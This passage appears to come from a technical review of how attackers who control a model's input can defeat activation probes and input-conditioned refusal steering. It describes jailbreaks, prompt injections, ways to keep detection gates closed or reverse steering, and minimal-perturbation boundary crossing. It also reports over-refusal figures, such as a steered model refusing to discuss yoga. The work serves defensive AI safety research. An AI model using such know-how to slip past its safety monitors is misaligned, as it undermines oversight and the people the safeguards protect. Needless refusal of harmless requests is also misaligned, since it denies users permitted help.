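# Adversarial manipulation of input-conditioned steering and activation-based safety controls

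## Steering, probes and the attacker who controls the input

Activation-based safety controls work on the numbers a language model computes internally, rather than on its input or output text. Some use a small classifier to score these numbers, and a high score flags or blocks the request. Others change the numbers while the model runs to make it more likely to refuse. Both kinds are used mainly against jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Classifiers of this kind are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse detectors now running in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini.

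Both kinds of safeguard rely on the model's activations, which depend on the input, and the person the safeguard is meant to stop is often the one writing that input. That person therefore has some influence over the safeguard, though how much is mostly an empirical question.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a contribution and adds it on, so that for the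 token at position i, in the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a layer does this:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream and its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, so the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about everything before it. Researchers studying refusal therefore often read activations at the last few tokens of the prompt.

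A direction is a vector in this space along which some property of the input or the behaviour varies. The simplest way to find one is to take a difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at a chosen layer and token position, do the same with a set of harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each type for this, which gave them one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. They then tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each type and kept the one that worked best at causing refusal when added and preventing it when removed. This test is necessary because subtraction only guarantees a vector that separates the two sets of prompts on average. Finding out whether the vector also controls what the model does requires intervening on the model. A vector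 is a refusal direction if adding it makes the model refuse and removing it makes the model comply.

Adding it is the basic form of steering. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, write the operation as

h' = h + λv

where h is the activation the model computed, v is a fixed vector prepared in advance (here, the refusal direction), λ is a number that sets the strength, and h' is what the rest of the model receives. A positive λ pushes towards refusal, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. The strength takes some tuning. As Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, note, a push that is too strong can make the output incoherent, while a weak one may do nothing.

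### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The linear version multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

s measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. A squashing function turns s into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe fires if that number exceeds a threshold. Ordinary logistic regression on labelled examples determines the weights. Running the probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

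A prompt produces activations at many tokens, so the designer has to choose how to combine their scores. The simplest choice is the mean, but Kramár and colleagues found that averaging rules did poorly on long inputs, where a short harmful passage sits among a lot of harmless text. They switched to rules that take the highest-scoring token or window. The combining rule is therefore part of the defence, and some inputs can make it less reliable.

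The probe's direction w and the difference in means r need not be the same, even though both separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) fitted both at the same point in a model. Amplifying r controlled refusal, but amplifying w did not, even though w was good at detecting harm. A steering defence with a detector therefore has one part that detects harm and another that steers the model, and an attack can defeat one while leaving the other intact.

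### Why the strength depends on the input

Always-on steering, the obvious defence, uses a single λ to push every input towards refusal, so it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, one model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows why no single λ solves this. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation reaches +1 along the refusal direction. One jailbreak leaves the activation at −3, so restoring the refusal takes a push of 4. A harmless question sits at −1, and the same push moves it to +3, so the model refuses that too. With a push of 1.5, the model answers both the harmless question and the jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues report that, in real models, different jailbreaks need different strengths and a strength fixed for all inputs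 raises false refusals.

In input-conditioned steering, the activations that the current input produces determine whether steering is applied and how strongly. The formula becomes h' = h + λ(h)v, where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and λ(h) is the strength. The simplest case is a gate, which applies steering only when a score read from the activations passes a threshold. CAST, by Lee and colleagues, uses a gate, while AdaSteer computes a graded strength.

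The benefit of using a detector to decide when to steer is clearest in an experiment by Bosco and Srinivasan, who tested the same steering with and without one. They used Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a recurrent update in place of attention, and tested 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per condition. With no defence, three families of known jailbreak succeeded 98.0%, 81.5% and 87.0% of the time. Always-on steering cut those rates to 5.0%, 30.0% and 16.5%, and steering gated by the detector produced the same three rates. But the model refused 86.0% of the harmless prompts with always-on steering and 12.0% with gated steering, the same as with no defence.

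The 12% figure makes the gate look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless prompts were of the same kind as those used to train the detector. On OR-Bench-hard, a harder outside set, the gated model refused 46.3% of prompts. A plain rule that returned a stock refusal whenever the same detector fired did about as well there, refusing 47.5%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a detector spares harmless users from refusals, though the evidence for how many it will spare on unfamiliar traffic is rather weak.

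*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) points the same way in a broader comparison. It took harmful prompts that a given model had answered, generated close variants of each, and added harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. On Gemma 3 4B, always-on steering led the model to refuse 87.1% of the harmful set, but the model still answered only 28.4% of the harmless prompts. With AdaSteer, it refused 87.6% of the harmful set and answered 86.7% of the harmless prompts. The advantage was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the two methods were level on harmful prompts and the model answered 65.3% of the harmless ones under AdaSteer, against 47.8% under always-on steering and 97.1% with no steering. Conditioning on the input reduces the collateral damage, sometimes dramatically, but does not reliably remove it.

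The drawback of gating is that the defense depends on the detector. Steering with a fixed λ acts on every input, but gated steering acts only when the detector fires. Bosco and Srinivasan note in their discussion of limitations that an adversary who gets harmful content past the detector faces the undefended model.

### What the attacker can do and see

The attacker considered here can change the input but cannot directly edit the weights, stored vectors, thresholds or activations. This excludes some serious threats, since anyone who holds a model's weights can edit the refusal direction out of them and remove any steering rule. The restriction is appropriate for a service that someone other than the attacker operates.

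A model's input can include web pages, emails and documents as well as what the user types. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who places text in one of those other sources, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as the same technical problem with different victims.

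The attacker's access varies considerably between studies. At the lowest level, the attacker sends inputs and sees only the replies, as an ordinary customer does. Some experiments give slightly more, such as token probabilities or the detector's score. White-box access to the model includes its weights, activations and gradients (a gradient indicates how a small change to the input would change some internal or output value). Everyone has this access to open-weight models. The highest level is white-box access to both the model and the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which examines an activation-based jailbreak detector, lists the additional access as the detector's concept directions, its thresholds, and the stored activations its designers used to calibrate it.

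The last two levels are easy to confuse, because papers use "white-box" for either. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, and includes adaptive attacks, where the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defence. A test in which the attacker has the model's gradients but doesn't know about the probe is therefore weaker than the label suggests. But the gap between the two levels may be smaller in practice. The method for finding a refusal direction is public and takes a few hundred prompts, so someone with the model could plausibly estimate a direction close to the defender's, though not the exact threshold.

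Few real attackers will have full access. Nasr and colleagues defend it as a standard for evaluation on the usual grounds in computer security, that an evaluation should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance of it. That seems right, but a defence that fails against an attacker with full access may still work against some anonymous customers.

### Tokens and continuous inputs

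A text attack must consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by a tiny amount. Pixel values in images are nearly continuous, and NIST notes that gradient methods therefore apply to them directly. These methods also apply to embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts tokens, if an experimenter changes the embeddings directly instead of the text.

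The two continuous cases differ in practice. Anyone can upload an image to a model that accepts images, but adjusting embeddings requires running the model oneself, and the resulting vectors may not match any text that could be typed. A successful embedding attack shows that some pattern of activations gets past the defence, but not whether any sentence produces that pattern.

Failed text attacks also need careful interpretation, because the defence may be strong or the search may have been poor. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable. A standard one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps, with 512 model queries per step, to tune a 20-token suffix.

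### What the measures measure

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour despite the defence. Defence success rate, which Zhao and colleagues use, is the share of attacks that fail. Both rates depend on what is counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates count goals rather than attempts, and that a goal may count as met if any one of many tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1% and K = 392, the number of tries in one well-known study, this probability is 98%. The study had compared its own best-of-392 rate, 89%, with a single-try rate of 31% for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective.

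The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge, usually another model, that decides whether each reply was harmful. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge overcounts harmful replies for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

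The basic measures of a probe are its true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags). Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other across all thresholds, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for simple probes on data unlike their training data.

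A deployed probe runs at a single threshold, and probes with similar AUROCs can perform differently there. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two ways of building a harm detector from a few labels. Their AUROCs differed by only 0.03 to 0.05, but at a 5% false positive rate, one caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the other 62.8%.

An attack on a guarded model must both escape the detector and get a harmful answer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calculates a combined rate by multiplying the attack success rate by (1 − true-positive rate). If 80% of attacks work on the bare model and the detector flags 90% of attacks, the combined rate is 8%. This calculation is valid only if the attacks that work are as likely to be detected as the ones that don't. That is doubtful, because disguising a request well enough to escape detection may also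 make it less likely to get a harmful answer.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Some papers instead report the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Over-refusal depends heavily on the choice of harmless requests, as the jump from 12.0% to 46.3% for the same gate shows.

### Why old jailbreaks are a poor test

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay published jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks target other systems and predate the defence, and the designer may well have tuned the defence on similar ones. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a defence that rewrites prompts, is unusually explicit about this limitation. It separates attackers who do not know of any defence, attackers who know that one exists, and attackers who know the exact rule, and it states that experiments with fixed attacks test the defence only against the first group.

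Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones, even against a model with no added defence. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 12.2% of held-out harmful behaviours against an unmodified GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. An attacker that learned by trial and error against the same model succeeded on 94%. Testing only with the templates would have made the model seem fairly safe.

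Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. None of the 12 was a steering rule or an activation probe, so the result does not show how those would fare, but it is a strong reason to doubt the robustness of any that have been tested only against a fixed list of attacks. Surviving an adaptive attack is also limited evidence, because a better attacker may exist. On a subset of the study's scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

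## Rules that set steering strength from activations

An input-conditioned defence turns an activation h into a steering strength λ(h), which scales the steering vector v in h' = h + λ(h)v. Its designer chooses which layer and token to read, how to compute the strength, and which layers and tokens to change. These choices also determine what an attacker can influence.

### A switch with a threshold

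CAST (2024) has the simplest rule, a gate that uses two vectors. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering, and the refusal vector v is what the rule adds. Lee and colleagues write it as

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

where proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, sim is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and α is the fixed strength. The function f is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

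The similarity term is simpler than it looks. The projection of h lies either along c or directly opposite to it, so the term reduces to |h·c| / (|h||c|), the absolute cosine of the angle between the activation and the condition vector. This score runs from 0 to 1, ignores the length of h, and is the same for an activation that leans towards c as for one that leans equally far away. (In practice CAST also passes the projection through a squashing function, so the identity no longer holds exactly.)

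Whether CAST steers on a high or a low score depends on the model. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8B model, it checks the condition at layer 7 and steers when the score is below 0.048. In Zephyr, another open model, it checks at layer 2 and steers when the score is above 0.558. A grid search over the first half of the layers picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it, choosing the combination that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. CAST checks only the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds the refusal vector at later layers (15 and 17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro) throughout the reply.

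To find the condition vector c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. They then computed c with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They derived the refusal vector from 10,000 pairs, each with the same instruction followed by a refusing opening to the reply in one case and a complying opening in the other, and averaged the activations over the opening alone.

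On Hermes 2 Pro, adding the refusal vector to every input raised refusals from 19.3% to 98.0% on 450 harmful prompts, and from 1.0% to 91.8% on 500 harmless ones. When the vector was added only to inputs that met the condition, the model refused 83.3% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones. The drop from 98.0% to 83.3% presumably reflects harmful prompts that did not trigger the condition. None of the harmful prompts attempted a jailbreak. The scoring counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of words such as "illegal" or "consequences", even if the reply went on to help. This can inflate the refusal rate in every setup, so the comparison between setups is more reliable than the absolute rates.

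Designers can combine several conditions, for example to refuse a prompt about either hate speech or legal advice. They can also flip the comparison, so that the model refuses everything except one permitted subject. The model will then tend to refuse prompts that resemble nothing in the training data. Lee and colleagues found that flipped conditions extended to four categories of prompt absent from training, and that they worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others.

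The jailbreak detector JBShield also relies on thresholds. GAPS (2026) applies gating at a finer scale, using a posterior probability for each dimension of the activation, so for the same input it can change some dimensions and not others.

### Two fitted lines

AdaSteer (2025) replaces the switch with a graded strength, which it computes from two directions. Zhao and colleagues define them as

d_R = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

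d_H = mean(harmless, answered) − mean(harmful, answered)

Both groups of prompts in the first line are harmful, so d_R should mainly capture refusal. The model answered both groups in the second line, so d_H should mainly capture harmlessness. The simplest recipe for a refusal direction subtracts activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. This mixes the two properties, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones.

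For a new prompt, AdaSteer takes the activation h at the last token, subtracts μ, the mean for harmful prompts that the model answered, and measures the position along each direction:

p_R = (h − μ)·d_R

p_H = (h − μ)·d_H

Each position then gives a coefficient, and the coefficients scale two vectors:

λ_r = w_r p_R + b_r

λ_c = w_c p_H + b_c

h' = h + λ_r v_R + λ_c v_H

Here v_R equals d_R, and v_H is a vector that encourages compliance. The slope w_r is negative, so an input further against the refusal direction gets a stronger push towards refusal. The slope w_c is meant to be positive, so that an input that looks more harmless gets a stronger push towards compliance.

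Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered and tried different steering strengths to find the λ_r that made it refuse each one. They then fitted the refusal line to the pairs of position and λ_r. They call this logistic regression, though the published formula is a straight line. They fitted the compliance line in the same way, using harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and the λ_c at which it began to answer. A grid search then adjusted both lines on a validation set of harmless prompts and four popular handwritten jailbreaks. The method needs very little data. They used 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 for Qwen2.5 7B and 5 for Gemma 2 9B, with equal numbers of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones.

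AdaSteer also clips both coefficients, because very large values can break the model's output. On Llama, λ_r must stay between 0.08 and 0.22. The published formula for that model is λ_r = −0.02 p_R − 1.2, which reaches 0.08 at a position of −64 and 0.22 at −71. The test sets' average positions range from about −26 to −75, so the strength varies over only a small part of that range and is constant elsewhere. In practice, the refusal rule is closer to a switch between weak and strong steering than to a linear function.

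Even harmless prompts get the weak push. So do the jailbreaks produced by GCG, the automated suffix search, which had an average position of −26 and an average λ_r of 0.08. Llama refused 90% of the GCG prompts with AdaSteer and 60% without it, and that gain cannot come from a stronger refusal push, since these prompts got only the minimum. The difference between GCG prompts and harmless ones lay in the compliance coefficient, which averaged 0.01 for GCG and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the three harmless sets. (The published upper limit for this coefficient is 0.25, so the reported settings and averages do not quite agree.)

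The two pushes also turn out to act along the same line. Zhao and colleagues define the compliance vector as

v_H = d_R d_Rᵀ d_H

Because d_Rᵀ d_H is a single number, v_H is a multiple of d_R, and AdaSteer reverses the sign of v_H if it does not make the model more compliant. AdaSteer therefore uses two readings to set one net strength along the refusal direction, and the balance between them varies by layer.

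In ablations on Llama without this offset, the compliance term, the model still refused 91.57% of attacks but answered only 74.35% of harmless prompts, compared with 97.80% under the full method. Replacing v_H with a plain reversed refusal vector raised the harmless-prompt figure to 95.20%, so most of the benefit comes from having an offset at all.

AdaSteer reads p_R at layer 8 and p_H at layer 13 on Llama, but changes activations at every layer and token. It therefore has to compute the coefficients before steering begins.

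On Qwen, the fitted slope w_c was negative, the opposite of what the method's rationale predicts. At the chosen layer, most jailbreaks lay further in the supposedly harmless direction than the harmless prompts did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen does not clearly separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and they attribute the good results on Qwen to tuning on the validation set. The relationship between position and harmfulness evidently differs between models.

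### AdaSteer against seven fixed attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with other defences on seven published attacks, each applied to 100 harmful requests. One attack was a well-known role-play prompt, two searched automatically for effective wording, and four disguised the request with encodings, less common languages or nested tasks. The table gives the average defence success rates in per cent.

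| Model | No defence | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.14 | 63.43 | 91.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.43 | 42.00 | 91.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.29 | 34.14 | 85.86 |

The undefended Llama figure seems to be an error, because the seven individual rates average 44.57%. With that average as the baseline, the gain is still about 47 percentage points. Llama also answered more of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with AdaSteer (97.85%) than without it (94.40%).

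Nobody designed these attacks against the steering rule or searched for a prompt that would produce a low λ_r or a high λ_c, so the results show only how well AdaSteer covers known jailbreaks. Even this test of coverage somewhat favoured AdaSteer, because the role-play prompt came from the same list of popular jailbreaks as the four in the validation set, and the CAST baseline, according to Zhao and colleagues, distinguishes only plain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

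The size of AdaSteer's lead over CAST is also uncertain. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) tested CAST on the same Llama model with six of the same seven attack types and got very different results. CAST's success rate against one of the automated searches was 100% in the first study and 51% in the second. Against one of the encoding attacks, it was 0% in the first and 67% in the second. Both teams generated their own attack prompts and set up CAST themselves, and differences in how they did so can apparently matter as much as the choice of defence.

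### A map that nearly vanishes on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer itself has no threshold and no hand-built position score. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + λΔh

Δh is meant to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues get the first property from a null-space constraint. The null space of a set of activations is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. A matrix that acts only on those directions maps every activation in the set to zero.

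Suppose activations had three entries, and the third was always zero for harmless prompts. A map that multiplied the refusal direction r by the third entry would leave every harmless prompt unchanged, whatever its first two entries. A harmful prompt with a 1 in the third entry would get all of r.

Sheng and colleagues collected about 14,000 harmless prompts, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama activation, so there is probably no direction in which all the harmless activations are exactly zero. The method therefore approximates such directions. If the columns of H_b are the harmless activations, the eigenvalues of H_b H_bᵀ measure how much of those activations lies in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The method keeps the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, typically 60% of all directions, and treats those eigenvalues as zero. With the kept directions as the columns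 of a matrix Û, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything else from an activation. Setting Δ = Δ̃P makes the map respond only to what is left, though harmless activations still change slightly.

The harmful side is a regression. With 2,000 harmful activations as the columns of H_m, and a matrix R that repeats r once for each of them, the fit looks for the Δ̃ that makes Δ̃PH_m as close as possible to R, with a penalty α on large values. It has a closed-form solution:

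Δ̃ = R H_mᵀ Pᵀ (P H_m H_mᵀ Pᵀ + α P Pᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. Since every column of R is the same vector r, this solution always has the form r times a row of weights. The full rule therefore reduces to

h' = h + λ(u·h) r

for some fixed weight vector u. Sheng and colleagues describe AlphaSteer as constructing a steering vector for each input, but by this algebra only its size and sign depend on the input. The matrix is in effect a linear probe with no constant term, whose score sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. What distinguishes it from other probes is that u ignores the directions in which harmless activations are largest.

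The null-space constraint protects only harmless prompts that resemble those in H_b. No similar constraint guarantees strong steering on harmful prompts, so AlphaSteer relies on its regression to generalise from 2,000 examples, as any trained detector must generalise from its training data.

AlphaSteer generalised to the published attacks in the paper's tests, none of which appeared in the training data. On Llama, its reported average defence success rate was 91.93%, against 80.57% for CAST, although the individual rates average 92.7% and 83.1%. Adding r to every input stopped all the attacks, but the model then answered only 4.0% of a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. With AlphaSteer it answered 91.2%, close to the 92.4% with no defence.

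The most striking difference was in maths. With CAST, all three models tested scored zero on two sets of maths problems, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to the condition misclassifying maths as malicious. With AlphaSteer, Llama solved 84% of the easier set, compared with 81% without any defence. AlphaSteer's harmless training data included 900 maths problems, so it had been trained on this kind of prompt. CAST's result still shows a weakness of an on/off condition, which applies full-strength steering to any harmless prompt it misclassifies.

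### The smallest push across a boundary

The rules so far steer the model towards refusal. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead steers it back to the user's instruction. The method deals with prompt injections hidden in images, video and audio, where refusing would also deny the user an answer.

They trained a probe on activations from two kinds of example, one in which the reply followed the user's instruction and one in which it followed the injected one. A positive score, w·a + b, means that the activation a looks like following the injection. The rule subtracts a multiple of w, and chooses the multiple so that the new score is exactly −τ, a set margin on the safe side:

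w·(a − αw) + b = −τ

Solving for α, and taking zero if the answer is negative, gives

α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / |w|²)

If the score is 3, the margin is 2 and |w|² is 5, then α is 1 and the new score is −2. An activation that already scores −2 or lower stays the same. Since w is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, shifting the activation along w is the smallest change that reaches the margin. Lu and colleagues set τ from the average distance of the user-following training examples from the boundary, so that a corrected activation ends up among typical safe ones.

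Several mutually perpendicular probes could separate the two behaviours, but some of the resulting directions seemed to harm the model's answers. ARGUS therefore uses a weighted mixture of these directions, trained to make the correct answer to the user's question as likely as possible, and then fits the final probe along that mixture.

ARGUS steers only if a separate probe, at layer 6 for images and video and layer 8 for audio, flags an injection. It then applies a fixed strength for the first token of the reply and the strength from the formula for every later token, in layers 12 to 16. A last probe checks the final token, and ARGUS replaces the reply with a stock refusal if the model still seems to be following the injection.

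The ablations suggest that the closed form contributes little. In the image tests, the undefended model carried out the injected instruction in 25.1% of 1,000 samples, compared with 0.1% with ARGUS. Using the fixed strength throughout raised the ARGUS rate only to 0.7% and lowered accuracy on the user's question from 46.3% to 45.9%. On video, accuracy was slightly higher with the fixed strength. Removing the final check had a larger effect, raising the injection success rate on images to 4.3%.

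The first probe detected every injection in the test set. The injected instructions differed from those in training, but they all used one trigger phrase and one template. Lu and colleagues also assumed an attacker with no access to the model's weights. This result is therefore weak evidence that the probe would detect more varied injections, and even weaker evidence that it would detect ones designed to avoid it.

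### A projection measured from the centre

In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) present ASTRA, which defends models that take both images and text, mainly against images altered to cause a jailbreak. ASTRA subtracts a harmful direction v from the activation instead of adding a refusal direction. To find v, they took 16 altered images, estimated which parts of each contributed most to the jailbreak, and averaged the difference between the activations with and without those parts.

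An obvious rule would subtract more of v the more closely an activation aligns with it. But the activations for different inputs tend to cluster around a point far from the origin, so they all make similar angles with v. ASTRA therefore measures the angle from an average activation h₀:

h' = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · |h|, 0) · v/|v|

In a two-dimensional example, v is (0, 1), a harmless activation is at (10, 2) and a harmful one is at (10, 4). Measured from the origin, both activations have a positive cosine with v, so the rule would change both. Measured from h₀ = (10, 3), the harmless activation lies directly opposite to v and stays unchanged, while the harmful one lies exactly along v and gets the full correction. The choice of h₀ therefore determines which inputs the rule treats as harmful. Wang and colleagues computed h₀ as an average over many image and text queries.

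ASTRA applies steering only at the tokens the model generates. It recomputes the strength at each token, so unlike in CAST and AdaSteer, the correction can grow or shrink during a reply.

In ASTRA's jailbreak tests on MiniGPT-4, a model that takes images and text, altered images succeeded 44.55–53.64% of the time without the defence and 9.09–15.46% with it, depending on the size of the alterations. On Qwen2-VL, the success rate fell from 67.27–76.36% to 5.00–18.18%. For each size of alteration, the harmful direction came from images altered by the same amount, so the defence was well matched to the attack in these tests.

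### Three types of rule

The table groups the rules by how they compute steering strength. The types overlap somewhat, since ARGUS also has a detection gate and AlphaSteer's map reduces to a score that scales a fixed vector.

| Type | Rule | What sets the strength | What the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CAST | Whether the prompt's similarity to a condition vector is on the chosen side of a threshold | Adds a refusal vector at later layers throughout the reply |
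| Threshold | GAPS | A posterior probability for each dimension | Individual dimensions of the activation |
| Proportional | AdaSteer | Positions along two directions at the last prompt token, within fixed limits | Adds refusal and compliance vectors at all layers and tokens |
| Proportional | ARGUS | The distance to a set margin beyond a probe's boundary | Moves each generated token after the first towards following the user |
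| Proportional | ASTRA | Alignment with a harmful direction, measured from an average activation | Subtracts the harmful direction from each generated token |
| Learned map | AlphaSteer | A matrix fitted to give almost zero on harmless activations | Adds a multiple of the refusal direction at middle layers |

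## How an input can weaken, switch off or reverse the intervention

A harmful request can get past an input-conditioned steering rule in four ways: the push towards refusal is too weak, the gate stays closed, the net edit points towards compliance, or the model answers despite a correct edit.

A steering push can be too weak if its strength is capped. AdaSteer's refusal coefficient on Llama stops growing at a position of about −71, so any input further from refusal than that gets the same push. Removing the cap would not solve the problem, because too much steering degrades the model's output (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*).

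If the gate stays closed, the model isn't steered and the attacker faces an undefended model. Gates can also fail on ordinary inputs. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three open models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions, then tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged. Compared with steering every question, the gate was meant to keep at least 80% of the benefit on questions where the model was guessing, and to at least halve the needless "I don't know" answers on questions it had got right. The gate met both conditions on only one of the three models.

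A net edit can point the wrong way if the rule can push in both directions. Lu and colleagues found that their direction for resisting prompt injections worked equally well in reverse. Pushing the opposite way along it made models follow injected instructions more often and the user's less often. Reversal is worse than a closed gate because it can make a model answer a request that it would have refused without the defence.

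Finally, the activation may have the value the designer intended without producing the intended behaviour. A steering rule sets a coordinate at certain layers, but the reply depends on what later layers compute from the whole activation. In the "I don't know" experiment, Sadeghi and Becker also steered every question along the same direction, at a strength set by its effect on unrelated text. The share of "I don't know" replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model's wrong answer kept changing between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

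### The distance to a boundary

A linear probe with weights w and constant b divides activation space along the boundary w·h + b = 0. The distance from an activation h to that boundary is

|w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4). The score is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance is 4. The shortest route runs straight along w, and moving 4 units that way takes h to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

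Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this distance in *DeepFool* (2015) as the size of the smallest change that fools a linear classifier. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes that change as −f(h)w/‖w‖², where f(h) is the score. ARGUS uses the same step, plus a safety margin, to move activations across its own boundary.

The score alone does not give the distance. Multiplying both w and b by ten raises the score in the example from 20 to 200, and brings the probe's output closer to 1, but the distance is still 4. A very confident probe may therefore be easy to fool. (CAST compares a cosine with a threshold, so its boundary is a cone and the formula holds only approximately, for small changes.)

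High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large distance either. Accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that fall on the correct side, and a probe can achieve it by using a feature that barely varies. Suppose activations have two entries. Harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 on average in the first entry, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group, and by only 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe that reads only the second entry can put its threshold halfway between the two averages, five standard deviations from each. If the variation follows a bell curve, the probe will misclassify fewer than one ordinary prompt in a million. But a change of about 0.5 in the second entry, a tenth of the first entry's standard deviation, takes a typical harmful prompt across the boundary.

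Training for accuracy tends to produce this sort of probe. When both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the direction that separates them best is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in their means. If the two entries vary independently within each group, each entry's weight is its difference in means divided by its variance. In the example, the first entry's weight is 10/25 = 0.4 and the second's is 1/0.01 = 100.

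Random noise is a poor test of this weakness because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, very little of it points along w. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the random noise needed to fool a linear classifier in d dimensions is roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that fools it. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions, that factor is 64. An attacker who can choose the change, but only within a random 1% of the dimensions, needs one about 10 times as long as the shortest, rather than 64 times.

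*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a task where retraining would not help. Any linear classifier that makes no errors on this task has a robustness to adversarially chosen changes of at most 0.1, half the distance between the two group averages. With 2,500 dimensions, the most robust such classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times that size. By analogy, a gate could work well on ordinary inputs and under random noise while harmful activations sat very close to its boundary.

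### Four rules and five inputs

An invented example shows how these failures arise from the form of the rule. Each input has a harm score s and a refusal coordinate p, and the model refuses if p is above 0 after steering. The four rules change p as follows:

- Rule A, always-on steering, adds 2.
- Rule B, a gate, adds 2 only if s exceeds 2.
- Rule C adds 0.8(1 − p), which closes 80% of the gap between p and a target of 1.
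- Rule D does the same as C, then subtracts 1.2·max(0, 2 − s), a push towards compliance for inputs that look harmless.

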